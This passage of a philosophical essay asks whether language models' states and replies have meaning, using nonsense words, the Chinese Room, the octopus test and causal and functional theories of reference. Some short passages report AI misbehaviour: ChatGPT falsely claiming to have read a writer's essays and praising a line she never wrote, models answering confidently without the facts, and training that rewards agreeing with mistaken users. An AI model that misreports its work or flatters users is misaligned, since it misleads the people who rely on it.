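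One of the critique's statistical arguments is weaker. Across 8,000 replies, it finds that models scored higher the more often they agreed with a top scorer, with correlations above 0.95, and it takes this as a sign that the benchmark rewards a single style. But if the top model gets full marks on all 100 questions, agreement and score will rise together whatever the benchmark measures, because another model agrees with the top one exactly when it also gets full marks. The choice of judges is a better reason for caution. One of the three judges is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the critique lists among the top scorers, so that model's style of objecting may influence what counts as a good objection.

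In an easy follow-up, researchers could take the nonsense questions that a model answered as if they made sense, mix them with strange but sensible ones, and ask the model in a new conversation whether each made sense. If it sorted them well, it could detect the nonsense and had answered at least partly out of habit. If it sorted them badly, it would be more likely that the model had failed to notice the nonsense, though a bias towards "yes" like Gemma's could hide what it had detected.

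### People who don't notice

People also accept nonsense, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. In *Shades of Zero*, participants labelled impossible events "nonsense" 24% of the time and inconceivable events "impossible" 16% of the time, even though they had just read definitions and passed a practice test. With equal numbers of the two kinds of event, more than a fifth of the "nonsense" labels would have gone to events that are only physically impossible.

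Without such preparation, people can find nonsense profound. *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (Pennycook et al., 2015) asked people to rate sentences that a program had assembled from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". The sentences had familiar words and correct grammar, and people were asked how profound they were, not whether they meant anything. A chatbot that explains what such a sentence means is in a similar position.

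People also claim to know things that don't exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew financial terms, including invented ones such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms. This resembles Claude's answer about Karpathy, where Claude recognised the general subject and answered without knowing the particular fact. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases familiarity makes a mistake more likely.

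Most people who claim to know about "annualized credit", an invented term, can still explain what an invented term is and will withdraw the claim when told that this is one. They have the concept of an invented term but failed to apply it. A model that gives a straight answer to a nonsense question could be making the same mistake. Telling the model that the term is invented, and seeing what else it changes besides its definition, would test this. If it withdraws the definition but still relies on conclusions it drew from it, it has accepted the correction without understanding what follows.

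## What could make the model's state be about anything

When a model guesses that "zawk" means "chair", some numbers inside it change and affect its reply, but that alone doesn't make those numbers about chairs or the word "zawk". Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and they disagree over where it comes from.

A shopping list is about milk only because people use the marks on it to stand for milk, so the list has derived intentionality. A shopper's thought that the milk has run out seems to be about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers say that such a thought has original intentionality.

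A thought can have original rather than derived intentionality even if the thinker needed other people's help to have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others told them about it. Their thoughts are still about uranium, without anyone having to interpret them that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models are in a similar position.

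Nonsense words are a useful test of such claims. If a model's state for "elm" is about elms, that may be because people used the word to write about elms in its training text. Nobody has ever used "zawk" for anything, so if the model's state for "zawk" is about something, the explanation must lie in the model's training on other words, the relations among its states, its behaviour or its readers.

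### The room, the octopus and the ants

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a detailed manual in English. People pass in Chinese characters, and the manual tells him which characters to pass out. His answers would convince a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. The argument, which Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, discusses at length, runs roughly as follows:

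1. A program works on symbols only according to their form.
2. Working on symbols according to their form is not enough for grasping what they mean.
3. Minds grasp meanings.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle's Chinese room is supposed to show that form alone isn't enough for meaning, since Searle, following a manual, has everything a program has and still doesn't understand Chinese. Critics have long replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the manual and still not know Chinese.

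Havlík replies that neural networks now do things that Searle thought depended on biology, such as recognising faces without laborious geometry. But the thought experiment already assumes that the room performs perfectly, so better performance by real machines can't refute it. Havlík's more interesting reply is that even to follow the manual, the system must identify each symbol and its place among the others, which Havlík counts as a minimal kind of meaning. But this kind of meaning concerns only the symbols, since Searle, in the room, could know that a character occurs twice without knowing what it stands for.

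The manual could even include a rule that when the characters Searle receives form no Chinese word, he should reply with the characters for "That isn't a word". He would follow this rule without knowing that he had objected to anything.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument using a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus has access only to the form of the messages, that meaning is the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, and that nobody can work out this relation from form alone.

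Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore suppose that the octopus answers perfectly, and ask whether its messages would even then have any meaning of their own.

*On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) argues that a language model's states could be about something because of the texts it learns from. People have spent centuries recording what they know in those texts, and knowledge of a subject can rest on other knowledge, without direct contact with the subject. The octopus that eavesdrops on the islanders' messages is linked to coconuts through the islanders.

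Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point with an imaginary brain implant that records everything its owner sees, hears and does. A network could learn from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's life. It would have far richer data than the octopus, but all of it would come from other people's contact with the world. Adding sights and sounds therefore helps only if second-hand data can connect a system with the world, in which case text may be enough.

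This defence of the octopus doesn't apply to nonsense. If an islander falls asleep on the telegraph key and sends a random signal, the octopus receives a pattern with no link to anything the islander meant, though it may answer as smoothly as before.

Hilary Putnam used an ant to argue that resemblance is not enough for reference. The ant's track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw him, so it has not depicted him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example to words. Some ants leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend sends the same sentence in a text message. The friend has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved this, but the ants have said nothing. Sceptics think a model's output is like the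 trail, but Mandelkern and Linzen disagree, because a model's use of "Peano" has a history that leads back through its training text to Peano, which the trail lacks. The ant comparison fits a randomly generated nonword much better.

### Structure that fits more than one world

Perhaps a model's states are about the world because they share its structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe evidence of shared structure. After a few examples, GPT-3 did well at matching new colour words with numerical colour codes. Researchers also found simple mappings between the internal spaces of 12 text-only language models and those of 14 image models. The systems had apparently learned similar patterns from very different data.

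Putnam showed that one structure can fit many assignments of reference. Let π be any permutation of the objects in the world, meaning a rule that sends each object to an object, with exactly one object sent to each. Suppose every name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and every predicate is now true of π(*x*) exactly when it used to be true of *x*. Every sentence then keeps its truth value.

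| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reference after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | the Nile |
| "Rome" | Rome | Paris |
| "the Nile" | the Nile | Rome |
| "is a city" | Paris, Rome | the Nile, Paris |
| "is a river" | the Nile | Rome |

"Paris is a city" is still true, because "Paris" now refers to the Nile and "is a city" now applies to the Nile. "The Nile is a city" is still false. Three objects allow six such assignments, counting the ordinary one, and ten objects allow 3,628,800. The gostak sentence leaves its reference open because it gives so little information, but Putnam's argument applies even to a complete description of the world.

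A common reply is that reference requires more than making the right sentences true. "Paris" refers to Paris because people used it in dealing with that city, and a permutation of objects doesn't change this history. Putnam objected that a causal theory of reference is just more sentences, which a permutation can reinterpret too. But if the theory is correct, causal connections fix what words refer to whether or not anyone writes the theory down.

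Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses a related argument against language models in particular. Nissani treats a language as a one-to-one match between *N* concepts and *N* words, together with the probability of each word in each context. A model learns the words and the probabilities but not the match. Nissani then imagines beings in a completely different world who also have *N* concepts, none of which we share, but who use the same words with approximately the same probabilities. A model would learn the same thing from their texts as from ours, so it could not tell whether a word stood for one of our concepts or one of theirs. Nissani concludes that the model's words have no connection with concepts, and that the model understands nothing.

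It is doubtful whether beings who share none of our concepts are possible. Nissani reasons that our probabilities are possible because they exist, but this does not show that they are possible for such beings. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the meanings of logical words may depend entirely on how they relate to other words. If so, beings with a word that worked exactly like "and" would share at least that concept with us.

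Even if the beings are possible, Nissani's conclusion does not follow. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth could not have told water from the XYZ of Putnam's Twin Earth, yet their word "water" referred to H₂O. A model's training text likewise comes from our world, not the other one. The argument shows at most that the model could not tell which world it is in. To conclude that the model lacks understanding, Nissani must also show that it has no concepts of its own, and he mostly assumes this rather than proving it.

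The argument is strongest for nonwords. Its history of use can explain why "water" refers to one liquid and not another. But "gostak" has no history of use for anything, so nothing in its past can determine what it refers to if the relations among words don't.

### Chains that lead back to things

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer to things because of the words' causal history. In their example, everything that Luke knows about Peano comes from one short article, which wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke's beliefs fit Gödel better, but he can still refer to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. The details of Luke's beliefs therefore don't matter much to whom he refers to.

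If the article had instead come from a random generator and had read "Gostak proved that arithmetic is incomplete", Luke would have formed just as many beliefs. But on this account, "Gostak" in his messages would refer to nobody, because the name would not trace back to anyone. The same would be true for a model that learned the name from the article.

For ordinary words, the main dispute is over whether a model belongs to the speech community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on Saul Kripke's version of the causal theory, a speaker who borrows a reference must intend to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They suggest that an implicit intention might be enough, but leave open whether a model can have one.

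They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to the outside world, although he has never seen it. The example is a good answer to the view that reference requires experience of the thing, but a weaker answer to the view that it requires intentions, because Izzy plainly wants to get out, and people dispute whether a model wants anything.

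### Jobs that training gives to a state

Causal history explains how a state could be about uranium, but not how the state could be wrong. Ruth Millikan and others have tried to explain error through function, meaning what a state is supposed to do because of how it arose. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view, and natural selection kept them because they did so. On this account, a neuron that fires when there is no edge fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene.

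Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states functions too. Predicting the next token concerns only text. But developers also train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and they tell the raters to favour truthful ones. A false answer then counts as a failure because it doesn't match the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prompts can set standards of this kind for a single task. Even pretraining might do so in narrow areas, since the best way to predict the next move in a game record is to learn the rules.

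A weakness of the account is that raters reward answers they believe or like, which may not be true. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites evidence that raters often prefer answers that support a mistaken user. Training on such ratings may give a model the function of winning approval. Training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, avoids this problem but covers far fewer subjects.

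Nonsense also raises the question of whether a function extends to inputs unlike any in training. Functions must extend to some new cases. An edge neuron that fires at the edge of an aeroplane's wing represents an edge, even though the visual system evolved before there were aeroplanes. Functions also extend to some misfires. If you press gently on a closed eye, you may see a patch of light. One function of your visual system is to indicate light, so on this account it represents light that isn't there, though nobody would say that the pressure of a finger means "light".

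Nonsense may affect a model in much the same way. If "slithy toves" activates states that acquired their functions from texts about toads and slime, those states are about toads and slime, and they are misfiring because there are no toads. This does not show that "slithy toves" means slimy toads, or that the model has found out what the phrase means. There must be a limit to what counts as misfiring, because a thermometer that melts in a furnace no longer gives even a wrong reading. Artificial points far from every token may be beyond that limit for a language model, since it is hard to say what would count as handling them correctly.

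The functional account gives more reason to think that a model can represent the string itself. Earlier experiments found internal signals for unfamiliar names, which chat training had apparently connected to declining to answer. If such a signal helped the model decline in the right cases, and training strengthened the connection for that reason, then the signal has the function of marking names the model knows too little about. It can also be wrong, as when a model recognises a name and answers confidently without knowing the facts. So a model's state could have original intentionality about a string that is itself about nothing, though the signal would represent the string as unfamiliar rather than as nonsense.

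### Relations among concepts, and interpretation

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed in 2022 that meanings consist in relations among concepts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe this as a reply to the octopus argument. Language models clearly capture many relations of inference and similarity, so on this view they can use words meaningfully without perceiving what the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts would be coherent, so something outside the network must determine which one fits our world.

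Every string gets an embedding, and every embedding is at some distance from every other. If its position relative to other embeddings were enough to give a string meaning, "Xq vbnfk wpzt" would have a meaning. Someone who holds that meaning comes from these relations should therefore count only the ones that the model uses in inference. "Chair" then has a rich meaning, "gostak" has little more than the role of a singular noun, and random characters have no meaning.

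According to interpretationism, a view held by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if the hypothesis that it has them, and that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say that, roughly, a good explanation should be simpler than its rivals and predict what the system would do in many other circumstances. Gravitation predicts an apple's behaviour better than a supposed desire to reach the ground does. But a person's desire for coffee explains a trip to a café much more simply than cell biology could.

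This suggests a way to investigate a nonword. Suppose a model defines "zawk" as "chair". If it then answers that people can sit on a zawk, that probably nobody ever drank one, and that a carpenter could repair one with a broken leg, the hypothesis that it believes zawks are chairs predicts its answers well. If its answers describe a different kind of thing each time, a better hypothesis is that it produces whatever suits the wording of the question. But nonsense removes a check that interpreters usually have. Davidson advised them to assume that most of what a speaker believes is true. There are no truths about zawks for a model to believe, so the interpreter can only check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

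In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced language models have beliefs, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from the fact that models answer questions, and reason that whoever answers a question knows something and so believes something. This reasoning is least convincing for nonsense. A model that explains what a gostak is doesn't know what a gostak is, because there is nothing to know. If Cappelen's 2013 account of illusions of thought is also correct, a model with a mind could be under such an illusion, falsely believing that it had had a thought about gostaks.

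### Names that a model makes up

Every name is new at first, so a nonword can come to refer to something even if nobody has used it before. Parents can name a baby "Zawk", and from then on the name refers to the baby. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model can introduce a name in a similar way.

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. The training text almost certainly never used "Marion Starlight" for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. They also proposed a test in which a model draws a new picture out of text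 characters and names its parts, so that the objects are new as well as the names. They expected models to succeed at this but reported no systematic results.

The examples are a problem for the view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which only pass on what people have put into them. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which human intentions might still supply the reference:

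- The raters who helped to train the model might supply it. But Lederman and Mahowald think that models without such training could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer. But if one team built a model to measure the probabilities of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
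- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt, and they think that the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply the reference. They find this the most promising option, but it has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind happens to form in the sand means nothing, even though people can read it as easily as any other.

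Lederman and Mahowald then turn to interpretationism. The simplest explanation of what ChatGPT wrote may be that it intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this explanation would also predict its answers to further questions. If so, anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this is evidence, not proof, and allow that someone could deny that the new name refers to anything.

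ChatGPT may also have had nobody in mind when it wrote the name. Many people were born in the eighteenth century, and the model could have settled on Robespierre only as it added details. Researchers could test this by stopping the reply just after the name and having the model continue it many times. If some continuations described Danton or Marat, the name would not yet have referred to Robespierre. If they all described Robespierre, that would support the idea that the model had chosen him from the start, and researchers could then look for the choice in its internal state.

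If models can coin names, a model that replies "A gostak is a small brass gear" might be giving the word a meaning for the rest of the conversation, as Humpty Dumpty did with "brillig". It would then have a concept of what "gostak" means in its own usage, but it would not have discovered what the original sentence meant.

### One string with two histories

Suppose a zoo's log contains the sentence "The keeper washed a seal at noon on 3 May." A program disguises it by replacing four words with nonwords: "The glorp fenned a trabe at mizzle on 3 May." Separately, a random generator picks a sentence frame, fills the gaps with nonwords, and happens to print the same string. This is possible but very unlikely. Even if the generator has picked the right frame, the chance is one in a trillion with 1,000 nonwords to choose from for each of the four gaps.

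Someone gives each copy of the string to the same model, with the same settings and the same request for a translation. The model goes through the same internal states both times and, by luck, replies with the zoo's original sentence. The theories of intentionality disagree about whether these identical states have the same content.

| Account | Content of the model's state | Meaning of the English reply |
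|---|---|---|
| Causal chains | Different, if the disguise passes on reference; otherwise the nonwords contribute none | The same in general, but only the reply to the disguised text could be about that keeper |
| Function from training | The same, but correct for the disguised text and mistaken for the random string | The same |
| Relations among concepts | The same | The same |
| Interpretation of behaviour | The same, unless the interpreter also considers where the string came from | The same |
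| Searle and Nissani | None for the model | Only what people give it |

The causal account is the hardest to apply. The program replaced "seal" with "trabe", so a causal chain runs from the seal, through the log, to the nonword. Lederman and Mahowald say that a photocopier can pass on reference by accident, so perhaps the program can too. If it can, the model's two identical states differ in content, much as "water" differs between Earth and Twin Earth. But a photocopier would have printed "otter" if the log had said "otter", whereas the program might still have printed "trabe", because it pairs words and nonwords at random. "Peano" is also an arbitrary sound, but a community keeps using it for the same man. No such practice links "trabe" to seals in a single disguised sentence. Only the key links them, and the model never receives it. So it is doubtful that the model's state is about the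 seal at the zoo, even when its translation is perfect.

The functional account handles the case more naturally. If the request for a translation gives the model's state the function of indicating what the original text says, then the state has that function with both the disguised string, where it succeeds, and the random one, where it fails. We should expect that a representation can fail this way, since a false belief can feel just like a true one. On this account, a model's state could also be about seals even when the string that caused it is about nothing.

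In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt argues that the meaning of the English reply comes from the reader rather than the model. He distinguishes the text around a word, which he calls co-text, from the wider context of human life in which people use it. A person can learn roughly what a *shehnai* is by hearing that it is like an Indian oboe, but only because they already understand some of the other words. According to Durt, a model has only co-text, and its output becomes meaningful when people interpret it in a context they share.

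The reader can't be the only source of the reply's meaning, though Durt may be right about understanding. If readers supplied all of it, a sentence formed by wind in the sand would mean as much as a letter from a friend. Lederman and Mahowald explain the difference better. A program that picks words at random from a book copies meaningful words, but it doesn't produce a meaningful sentence, even if the words happen to come out in a sensible order. A language model reliably produces intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible. Its sentences can therefore get their meaning from the people who wrote that text, even if nobody wrote those exact sentences and the model has no mind.

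Stone and Stojnić also hold that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings without any intentions behind them. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It claimed to have read every word and praised a line she had never written. People can call these claims fabrications only because the sentences were meaningful and false.

The reply to the random string, "The keeper washed a seal at noon on 3 May", likewise has its ordinary English meaning, which comes from neither the model nor the reader. It is wrong as a translation because there was nothing to translate. A reader who trusts it will take "trabe" to mean "seal". That is correct for the disguised text, where the program replaced "seal" with "trabe", but in the random string the reader has given the word a meaning it did not have.
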